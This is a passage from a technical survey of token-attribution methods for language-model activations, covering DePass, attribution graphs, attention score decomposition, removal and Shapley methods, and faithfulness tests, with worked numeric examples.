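With attention and divisors frozen, the model determines steps 1 to 3 but not step 4. In step 4, a neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of the parts, and nothing in the model specifies how much of the result each part produced. Any set of shares that adds up to one reproduces the hidden state exactly, so completeness gives no reason to choose one set over another.

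Suppose three tokens contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron's input, which is then 2. Four published rules divide the neuron's output as follows:

| Rule | Shares of the three tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, used by DePass | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 1 |
| Subtract the minimum, then divide by the sum | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 1 |
| Proportional to the contribution | 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 |
| Proportional, with a floor under the divisor | 0.625, 0.208, −0.417 | 0.417 |

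Relevance propagation follows the proportional rule when it treats the nonlinear function as a constant multiplier. This rule shows that the last token contributed negatively to the neuron, while softmax gives that token a small positive share. But proportional shares become huge when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 would get shares of 100 and −99. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) prevents this by never dividing by less than 80% of the summed absolute contributions. The modified rule, the last in the table, does not preserve exact completeness.

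Softmax has peculiarities of its own. A token that contributes nothing still gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. If one token contributes 3 and nine others contribute nothing, it gets only 69% of the neuron's output, and less as the text gets longer. (Taken literally, the formula even gives shares to tokens that come after position $i$, unless the software leaves them out.)

The scores also depend on how the analyst divides the text into parts. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the three tokens of the surname "Darrieux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, for a total of 6.05. The name scores only 4.12 when DePass treats it as a single part from the start, even though the model's computation is the same. The proportional rule would give the same total both ways, because it is linear in the parts.

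Hong and colleagues call the origin of their rule "heuristic" and defend it by its results. They ranked the tokens of short factual prompts, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and removed the top tenth. The probability that Llama-2-7B gave to the correct answer fell by an average of 80.8% with softmax shares, 64.8% with the second rule in the table, and 59.4% with the proportional rule. Softmax found the important words more often, so there is good reason to use it for ranking. The experiment doesn't test the sizes of the scores, and it removes only about one token from prompts this short.

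Requiring the scores for each step to combine into the score for the whole layer could make the choice less arbitrary. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients separately to a layer's attention and MLP steps, multiplies the results, and compares the product with integrated gradients over the whole layer. A method that passes this check is at least self-consistent, but integrated gradients still requires choosing a baseline and a path.

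### Masking misleading tokens

The most informative test of DePass uses an internal target. Hong and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states to tell truthful statements from untruthful ones. They then gave models a question with a false statement, such as one saying that someone's mother tongue was French when it was Korean, removed some tokens, and asked again.

TACS (Truth-Aware Context Selection) removes the activating tokens, those where the classifiers detect untruthfulness. DePass tries to remove the driving tokens instead. It starts from the same positions, works out which input tokens contributed most to the untruthful activation there, and removes as many tokens as TACS does.

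| Model and dataset | No added information | With misinformation | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.52% | 10.16% | 25.68% | 43.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.63% | 3.30% | 16.03% | 59.16% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.24% | 46.14% | 60.10% | 51.90% |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.23% | 47.25% | 68.42% | 64.87% |

On CounterFact, where the model completes a factual statement, DePass did better with all six models. For Llama-2-7B, it recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to the false statement. On TruthfulQA, where the model chooses between two answers, it did better with the four Llama models but worse with both Qwen models. Qwen2-1.5B scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. The CounterFact results are good evidence that the driving tokens often differ from the activating ones, and that DePass can find them. But the experiments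 didn't test deleting randomly chosen tokens, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would come from deleting any part of a short false sentence.

Hong and colleagues also applied DePass to sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature described as "climate change and its associated impacts" fired on "change" with a value of 15.69. The preceding word, "climate", contributed 16.50, and "change" itself only 0.56. The feature fired again on "environmental", 21 tokens after "climate", with a value of 7.47, to which "climate" contributed 9.44 and "environmental" −0.66. In another text, an economics feature fired on the word "and", and the largest contribution came from "economics", 28 tokens earlier. The scores make the desired distinction between the token where a feature fires and the tokens that drive it, but these are individual case studies, and the researchers didn't remove the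 words to check whether the features stopped firing.

### Attribution graphs

Transcoders can avoid the sharing rule because their features can replace an MLP's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, whose nodes are token embeddings, active features and possible next tokens. Each feature in its cross-layer transcoders can add to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

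Between two features there is now no neuron. Whatever an earlier feature does through an intermediate MLP appears in the graph as its effect on other features, which are nodes themselves. What remains is the residual stream, attention and normalization, and these are linear once the attention weights and divisors are frozen. If feature $s$ at position $j$ has activation $c_s$, its effect on feature $t$ at position $i$ through one head is

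$$c_s\, a_{ij}\,(u_s W_{OV} \cdot m_t)$$

up to the frozen divisors, where $u_s$ is the decoder vector of $s$ and $m_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$. This is the per-head contribution from before, with the feature's decoder vector in place of the whole vector at $j$. Summing over all routes through heads and the residual stream gives the edge from $s$ to $t$. The edges into $t$ add up exactly to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it fires. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, provide open software that computes all the edges into one feature with a single backward pass.

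The transcoder never reproduces the MLP perfectly, so the graph also needs error nodes, which add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. With them, every activation on the chosen prompt matches the original model's. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one.

Some edges lead directly from a token's embedding to the target, but most of the input usually comes from other features. To get token scores, one has to follow these back as well. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Here is a small invented graph for a feature that fires on "Africa":

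```
embedding of "coffee" --0.9--> coffee feature --0.6--> target
error at "coffee" -----0.1--> coffee feature
embedding of "Africa" -------------------------0.2--> target
error at "Africa" -----------------------------0.2--> target
```

"Coffee" has an influence of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and "Africa" one of 0.2. The remaining 0.26 comes from error nodes. For a graph with many layers, a matrix formula adds up all the paths at once. If $A$ holds the rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

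$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The edges are exact, but this summary again relies on a sharing rule. The rule uses absolute values, so edges of −1 and 3 become shares of 0.25 and 0.75, which no longer show which tokens lowered the target's value.

The share of influence that reaches the tokens without passing through an error node (0.74 in the example) corresponds to the replacement score in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) and other work, where the target is usually a predicted token. On one prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. Results can be much worse on unusual text. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the model's refusal back to the words that caused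 it.

Even a graph with few errors might describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use. To check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time in 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graph's influence values. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also disturbed the model and the graph's version of it in the same way. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains through many features are therefore less trustworthy than single edges.

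Most published graphs explain a predicted token, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs for the concept that a linear probe detects inside the model.

### Why attention looked there

DePass and attribution graphs both trace the information that attention moved between tokens, but they don't explain why attention weighted those tokens as it did. Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on and just after the letter "B" in the list of options. That is correct, but the model must first have identified 1945 as the right year, and the graph omits this step.

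Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replied to this objection by decomposing the match scores that attention computes before softmax. A match score is a product of the vectors at two positions, $x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top$, where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

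$$\sum_{s,t} c_s c_t\,\big(u_s W_{QK}\, u_t^\top\big)$$

plus terms for constants and errors. Here $s$ runs over the features at the attending position and $t$ over those at the position it attends to. A hundred active features on each side make 10,000 pairs, but the researchers found that a few kinds of pair often dominate.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that fetched "B" responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of that option. Suppressing these features there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. The result was less expected when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow or red. Similar features on "banana" fed the answer for both colours, but different heads carried them. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input these heads used to choose where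 to attend changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A method with frozen attention would have missed the colour's role.

This is a real advance, but it explains match scores and not attention weights, which also depend on the match scores of other positions. In the "Mara Voss" example, "Voss" had a weight of 0.9. If one other position reached the same match score, that weight would drop to 0.48, even though the score for "Voss" had not changed. Kamath and colleagues cannot automatically find such positions. They also had to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders to keep track of individual heads, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear. And they could not fully trace the "correct answer" features back to the question, because error nodes interrupted the path.

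Other researchers have tried to simplify the pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few readable subspaces, such as one for semantic categories. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse.

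These methods explain individual heads or edges, whereas UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, scores input tokens by passing credit backwards from the target. When credit reaches a position that a head attended to, UNPACK splits it into three equal parts. One part goes to whatever supplied the content that the head copied. The other two go to whatever produced the match, one at the attending position and one at the attended position.

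In the "Mara Voss" example, frozen attention gave "Voss" all 9 units. UNPACK gives 3 to "Voss" for its content and 3 to the second "Mara" for its side of the match. The other 3 go to the mark at "Voss" showing that the previous token was "Mara". Another head wrote that mark, so UNPACK splits these 3 units again, giving 2 to the first "Mara" and 1 to "Voss". The final scores are 2 for the first "Mara", 4 for "Voss" and 3 for the second "Mara", which still add up to 9. Unlike the scores based on derivatives, this division stays the same as the attention weight approaches 1.

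The equal thirds are a choice, and putting all the weight on content would bring back the scores of 0, 9 and 0. Experiments have not settled which weighting is right. Chen and colleagues erased tokens from 300 sentences in order of their scores and measured how much sooner GPT-2 Small lost its prediction when the highest-scoring tokens went first. UNPACK reached 0.085 and AttnLRP 0.066. But Information Flow Routes, an older method whose scores have no sign and don't depend on which token the model predicts, reached 0.084. Because such scores do almost as well as UNPACK's, the test is weak evidence of whether credit for directing attention went to the right tokens.

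They also checked UNPACK on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where earlier experiments had established the heads that produce the answer "Alice". UNPACK ranked these heads near the top of the lists for the right kind of input. It also gave high credit to components in the model's first layer. On matched sentences with no repeated name, those components still got high credit, while the credit of the established heads dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first layer makes a roughly constant contribution to every prompt, so a large contribution doesn't necessarily mean that a component matters for the task.

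## Scores from removing or replacing tokens

Derivatives and decompositions estimate what each token contributed from a single run of the model on the original text. Removal measures it directly, by changing a token, running the model again and seeing how far the activation falls. If $f(x)$ is the target on the full text and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ is the target without token $i$, the token's score is

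$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The second run recomputes everything, including the attention weights, so removal also detects tokens that only affect where attention goes, such as the two occurrences of "Mara" that frozen attention missed. This requires one extra run per token.

Scoring tokens by removing them predates the transformer. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) left out each word of a sentence in turn and measured how far the network's vector for the sentence moved. The same procedure works for a query activation, where a token's score is the drop in cosine similarity to the original vector when that token is removed.

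### Neuron to Graph

Foote and colleagues automated the experiment in Neuron to Graph and ran it on all 18,432 MLP neurons of a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics card. For each neuron, they started from 1,024-token texts on which it was most active.

1. **Cutting.** They kept only the pivot, the token with the highest activation, and added the preceding tokens back one at a time, from right to left, until the activation at the pivot reached half its original value.
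2. **Importance.** They replaced each token of the shortened text with a padding token and computed
$$1 - \frac{\text{masked activation}}{\text{original activation}}$$
If the activation falls from 8 to 2, the importance is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. A token that makes no difference scores 0, and one that was holding the activation down gets a negative score.
3. **Substitution.** DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill in blanks, proposed likely replacements for each important context token. They kept the new texts in which the pivot still had more than half its activation.
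4. **Graph.** They stored each text as a path that runs backwards from the pivot. Important tokens appear on it by name, and all others become wildcards that match anything.

Here is a small invented graph for a neuron that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", counting each of these as one token:

```
stop <--- don't                     predicts 0.9 of the maximum
     <--- can't                     predicts 0.8
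     <--- (any token) <--- don't    predicts 0.6
```

To predict the neuron's activation on a new text, the program starts at each token and walks backwards through the graph. If it completes a path, it returns the value stored at the end. Otherwise, it returns zero.

One real neuron, in layer 4, fired only when "category: reptiles" was close by and "idae", the ending of family names such as "Gekkonidae", appeared at a varying distance before that. Foote and colleagues also searched the graphs for tokens that appeared both as pivot and as context, and found a neuron that fires on almost any token in a repeated sequence.

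Each graph was built from ten of the twenty texts that activated a neuron most strongly, then tested on how well it predicted the neuron's firing in the other ten. A neuron counted as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two.

| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of a token list | F1 of a list of exact phrases |
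|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The token list records which tokens the neuron fired on and ignores their context, so the gap between the graph and the list is a rough measure of what context adds. Context clearly helps, but in the last layer more than six in ten predicted firings were still false. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to the more abstract concepts in later layers, which can be worded in many ways. A graph of exact tokens built from ten texts will miss most of these wordings.

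The results also depend on the thresholds. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *N2G* that an importance threshold of 0.75 worked well for an earlier version of the method. At that threshold, a token becomes a wildcard if removing it cuts the activation by half.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adapted the method to sparse autoencoder features, to catch overly broad explanations with little compute. For example, one feature is for "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" had scored well in earlier work. Removing the word before "stop" shows that this explanation is too broad. The adapted method also adds a padding token at the start of the text to test whether the feature depends on absolute position. The quality of the graphs varied widely. One feature's graph had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had 0.06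 and 0.05.

### When either of two tokens is enough

Consider an invented feature that fires on "it" in "The coffee was hot, so she let the espresso cool before drinking it". Suppose its value is 6 when the text contains "drinking" and at least one word for coffee, and 0 otherwise. Removing "coffee" changes nothing, because "espresso" is still there, and removing "espresso" changes nothing either. Both words score 0, although removing them together would switch the feature off. (The unit $\min(1, a+b)$ had the same problem.)

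When several tokens are each necessary, the total is instead too high. In the "Mara Voss" example, the falls added up to far more than the target. Single removal doesn't satisfy completeness because its total can be too low or too high.

Cutting the text first, as Neuron to Graph does, partly solves the problem. The shortest text that activates the invented feature is "espresso cool before drinking it". It contains only one word for coffee, so replacing "espresso" now gives an importance of 1. But "coffee" gets no score, so an analyst would not learn that it could have taken the place of "espresso".

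Inserting tokens can reveal such causes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserts three of a feature's top tokens into unrelated text and measures whether the activation rises. This tests whether the tokens are sufficient to raise the activation, whereas removal tests whether they are necessary. The paper picks the tokens by how strongly the feature fires on them, so they may not be the driving tokens. One variant also inserts words that often precede them, which makes it more likely to include the driving tokens.

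How often redundancy matters depends on the text. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared single removal with Shapley values on the same small network, trained to judge how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. When a useful sentence was duplicated, single removal gave the copies scores near zero. Without duplicates, it did about as well as Shapley values, which take more computation. In a search for five planted sentences, single removal had an average recall of 0.685, compared with 0.655 for Shapley values estimated from 50 random orders and 0.688 for those estimated from 1,000. These scores concern sentences, not activations, but redundancy works the same way in both cases.

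### Shapley values and random subsets

Shapley values handle redundancy by also measuring a token's effect when other tokens are missing. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present, token $i$ scores

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The weights make this an average over all orders in which the tokens can be added. The three relevant words in the coffee example have six possible orders, and in each order the word that completes the requirement gets credit for the full activation of 6. "Drinking" completes it in four orders, and "coffee" and "espresso" in one each. Averaged over the six orders, their scores are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to the activation.

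An alternative that takes less compute is to remove random subsets of the text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps each part of the text with probability one half, records the target, and repeats. It then fits a linear model that predicts the target from which parts were present, and uses the model's weights as scores. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, so the number of runs can be smaller than the number of parts if only a few parts matter. One example needed 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences.

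| Token | Single removal | Shapley value | Linear fit to random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "espresso" | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "drinking" | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |

The last column assumes all subsets are available and leaves out LASSO's shrinkage. Only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the activation. The single-removal scores do so here by coincidence.

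The methods differ greatly in the number of runs they need:

| Method | Runs for $n$ tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | $n + 1$ | 21 | 101 |
| Shapley values within a sliding window of 3 | up to $8(n-2)$ | 144 | 784 |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders | about $50n$ | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | about 1 million | about $10^{30}$ |
| Linear fit to random subsets | chosen by the analyst | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 |

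*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proposes varying only the tokens inside a sliding window and leaving the rest of the text in place. This misses redundancy between tokens too far apart to share a window, because the duplicate outside the window is always present.

Sampling orders is more general, but guaranteed accuracy is expensive. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen and colleagues prove that if the target lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the sampling error after $M$ orders is at most

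$$B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

for all tokens at once. With 100 tokens, 50 orders and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to $0.58B$, which is too loose to be useful. Guaranteeing an error below $0.05B$ takes about 6,600 orders, or 660,000 runs. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, but an analyst who relies on a few dozen orders should repeat the sampling to see whether the ranking holds.

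Neither remedy works well with heavy repetition. If the invented text mentioned coffee ten times, each mention would have a Shapley value of about 0.05. The linear fit would give each one about 0.006, because a random half of the text almost always contains another mention. Removing all the mentions together solves this, but the analyst has to suspect the repetition first. Random halves also work badly for a feature that requires many tokens. If it requires five, only one subset in 32 contains them all, so 32 runs would activate the feature about once.

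A linear formula cannot represent a case where either of two tokens is enough. Representing that takes an additional term for the pair. In the simplest case, the formula adds 1 for each token present and subtracts 1 if both are. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) finds such terms by fitting decision trees to the results of random masking and extracting the interactions from the trees. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, and ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many. It also predicted the effects of masking roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear fit, which suggests that interactions matter in ordinary text. Its language experiments explained model outputs, but the procedure does not require the target to be an output.

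*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes exact Shapley values practical to compute by replacing the language model with a lookup that predicts each output token from the most similar passages in the context. The values are exact for the lookup, so they explain the language model only to the extent that the lookup behaves like the model.

Activations are easier to score than generated answers in one respect, because the same text always gives the same activation. Naudot and colleagues show that if a model samples its answers at random, the same subset of tokens can give two different results, so the Shapley scores may not add up correctly.

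### What to put in a token's place

Removing a token can mean several things, and each changes more than the token.

Deleting a token shifts every later token one position to the left and can leave ungrammatical text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention placeholders as an alternative, but they use deletion, mainly of whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text. Deleting a random half of the words would leave text very unlike the model's training data.

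Replacing a token with padding keeps the other tokens in their positions, but models rarely learn anything sensible about padding. Butler and colleagues use a mask symbol, which is natural for BERT-family models because it appears throughout their training, but models such as Llama are not trained with it.

Another method leaves the text alone and blocks attention to the token in every attention head. This avoids foreign symbols and shifted positions, but the weights on the remaining tokens must still sum to one, so they all grow. The attention head from the previous section added 1.5 at "Africa", of which "coffee", with a weight of 0.2, contributed 1.0. With "coffee" hidden, the weight on "Africa" rises from 0.7 to 0.875, the weight on "from" rises from 0.1 to 0.125, and the head adds 0.625. The total falls by 0.875 rather than 1.0 because the other tokens now contribute more.

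Replacing a token with a plausible word keeps the text natural, but the score then depends on which word is chosen. Replacing "coffee" with "tea" might leave a feature for hot drinks unchanged, whereas "zebras" would switch it off. Both results are correct, and together they show that the feature depends on the mention of a drink, but not on coffee in particular. Words suggested by a model like DistilBERT tend to be close in meaning to the original, so they help find what else activates a feature but are poor for estimating how much it depends on the original word.

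An activation can therefore fall because the model has lost the information it needed, or because the text has become strange. It can also rise for the second reason, for example if the feature responds to typing errors. A simple control is to replace words that should be irrelevant in the same way and see how much the activation varies. A fall that is no larger than this variation is not evidence of dependence. Trying two or three kinds of replacement helps too, since a real dependence should survive all of them. (Benchmarks built on masking have the same weakness.)

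### Cheaper estimates of removal effects

Several shortcuts make removal affordable for long texts. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine three of them to speed up single removal more than 300-fold:

- They store the model's intermediate results for the text before the removed part, which stays the same. This halves the computation without changing the scores.
- They remove whole paragraphs first and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter.
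- They let a smaller model from the same family stand in for the large one.

The first two shortcuts also work for activations. Scoring an activation in an early layer takes even less compute, because each run can stop at that layer. The third shortcut doesn't work, because a neuron in a model with 70 billion parameters has no known counterpart in one with 8 billion. Removing whole paragraphs also partly protects against redundancy, because it removes nearby duplicates together. In Liu and colleagues' data, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so redundancy within paragraphs seems to have been uncommon there.

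Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid new removals altogether by learning to predict their effects from attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head $h$ in each layer $\ell$ one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. A token's score is

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{a}^{\,\ell h}_{i}$$

where $\bar{a}^{\,\ell h}_{i}$ is the average attention that the generated tokens pay to token $i$ in that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 texts and hid random halves of the tokens from attention 32 times in each, about 64,000 runs in all. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlated as closely as possible with how probable the model found its original response.

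After this training, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The scores predicted removal effects about as well as linear fits that use many removals per text. Averaging all the heads equally, instead of using the learned coefficients, did much worse, especially with Phi-3.5-mini. Training on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself. But the scores, like the attention weights, ignore what each head copies from a token.

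*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a language model to predict in words whether removing some tokens would change an answer, and what the new answer would be.

Both methods predict effects on outputs, so an analyst would have to adapt AT2 to use it for an activation. The target would be the activation at one position $t$, and the analyst would leave out heads in later layers because they cannot affect it. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the value before ReLU is a better target, since the feature itself would be zero in most of the runs. (Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise convert probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.) The attention weights would be only those at position $t$. These don't show that "from" passed on information about "coffee", so the weights at earlier positions may also be necessary.

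The coefficients are the larger obstacle. Different features rely on different heads, so each feature needs its own set, whereas AT2 can use one set for all texts because its target is always the probability of generated text. The removal runs can be shared, since one run yields the activations of every feature in the model. Sharing works for neurons that are active on many tokens. But a feature that fires on one token in a million would probably not fire in any of 2,000 randomly chosen short texts, so it would need removal runs on texts chosen for it.

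## Tests of whether the scores are right

The methods described so far can give very different answers for the same text. In the "Mara Voss" example, the three tokens score 0, 9 and 0 with frozen attention; 2, 4 and 3 with UNPACK; and 8, 9 and 8 with single removal. Nobody has a list of the true driving tokens to check these scores against, so researchers change the high-scoring tokens and see whether the target falls, or construct cases where they know the cause in advance. Nearly all of this work is on explaining a model's output, so the results may not hold for an activation inside the model.

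### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests mask tokens in order of their scores. For comprehensiveness, the tester removes tokens from the top of the ranking down and averages the fall in the target over all steps. For sufficiency, the tester starts with an empty text, puts the tokens back in the same order, and averages how far the target still is from its full value. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write the two as

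$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\big]$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the text without its $l$ highest-scoring tokens, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ contains only those tokens. Good scores have a high $\kappa$ and a low $\sigma$.

The invented coffee feature had a value of 6 when the text contained "drinking" and at least one of "coffee" and "espresso". Ranking just these three words gives:

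| Ranking | Falls during removal | $\kappa$ | Shortfalls during insertion | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drinking", "coffee", "espresso" | 0, 6, 6, 6 | 4.5 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 3 |
| "coffee", "drinking", "espresso" | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 3 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 3 |
| "coffee", "espresso", "drinking" | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 3 | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 4.5 |

Only comprehensiveness distinguishes the first ranking from the second, and only sufficiency distinguishes the second from the third. Both tests use only the order of the scores. The Shapley values of 4, 1 and 1 and the single-removal scores of 6, 0 and 0 both put "drinking" first, so they get identical results. Masking therefore cannot show which set of scores has the right sizes.

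Removing many tokens leaves even stranger text than removing one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measures sufficiency while keeping 5% to 50% of the tokens. At 5%, a 20-token sentence shrinks to one token, and the model may be unable to respond sensibly to it, even if the token is well chosen.

### The advantage of scores based on masking

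Single removal scores each token by the fall caused by removing it alone, so it is certain to win some of these tests. One test computes the rank correlation between a method's scores and those same falls, and Zhou and Shah point out that single removal always reaches a correlation of 1. It is also the best possible method in a test of whether removing the top-scoring token changes the model's decision.

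Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured by removing many tokens together, so single removal has no such guarantee. But a method can search for the ranking that scores best on them. Zhou and Shah did this for a sentiment classifier, on sentences averaging 19 words. They built the ranking word by word and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The last column is $\kappa - \sigma$.

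| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME (linear fit to random subsets) | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Single removal | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

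The three best methods all work by masking many combinations of words. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search exploited quirks of the classifier, and they recommend using it. That is reasonable for short texts if the analyst wants to know the effect of masking. Because these methods measure that effect directly, a good result is more informative for a method that never masks anything and has to predict it.

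### How much text a test keeps

Two newer tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. With scores between 0 and 1, Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and sets it to zero otherwise. Soft-NC instead zeroes each embedding with a probability equal to its score, so high-scoring tokens are usually removed. Both tests then measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

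Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that Soft-NS favours methods with high average scores, because the expected number of tokens it keeps is the sum of the scores. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 80 words on average with random scores, and between 18 and 21 with four gradient-based methods. The random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients, the best of those four methods, reached only 0.089.

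Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 1.1 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.6. Raising the first set of scores to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ makes it identical to the second. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

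After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets. The correction removes a real bias, but the comprehensiveness test still doesn't distinguish well between methods. On one model, random scores (0.779) beat three established methods, including raw attention. On the other, all nine methods scored between 0.490 and 0.520, and random scores got 0.499. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, came first on both models, but by very little on the second.

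They also ran the tests with the attention weights fixed at their values on the original text. This is a poor check on scores that freeze attention, because the test leaves out the same effect as the scores. In the "Mara Voss" example, replacing the first "Mara" would not change the activation under fixed weights, so its score of 0 would look correct, but the activation would fall by 8 if the model recomputed its attention.

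### A comparison on Llama 3.1

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared nine scoring methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their own method, LTP, starts with the direction that raises the predicted token's logit (its score before the model computes probabilities) and passes it backwards through the network, much as RelP does. But at each attention head, LTP gives only half the weight to the content the head copies, and a quarter each to the query and the key.

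The tests remove tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. "Disruption" is the probability of the correct token after the highest-scoring tokens are removed, and "recovery" is its probability when only those tokens are kept. The table shows the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, so higher is better. Known 1000 contains factual sentences to complete, SQuAD v2.0 contains questions about a paragraph, and IMDb contains film reviews to classify.

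| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
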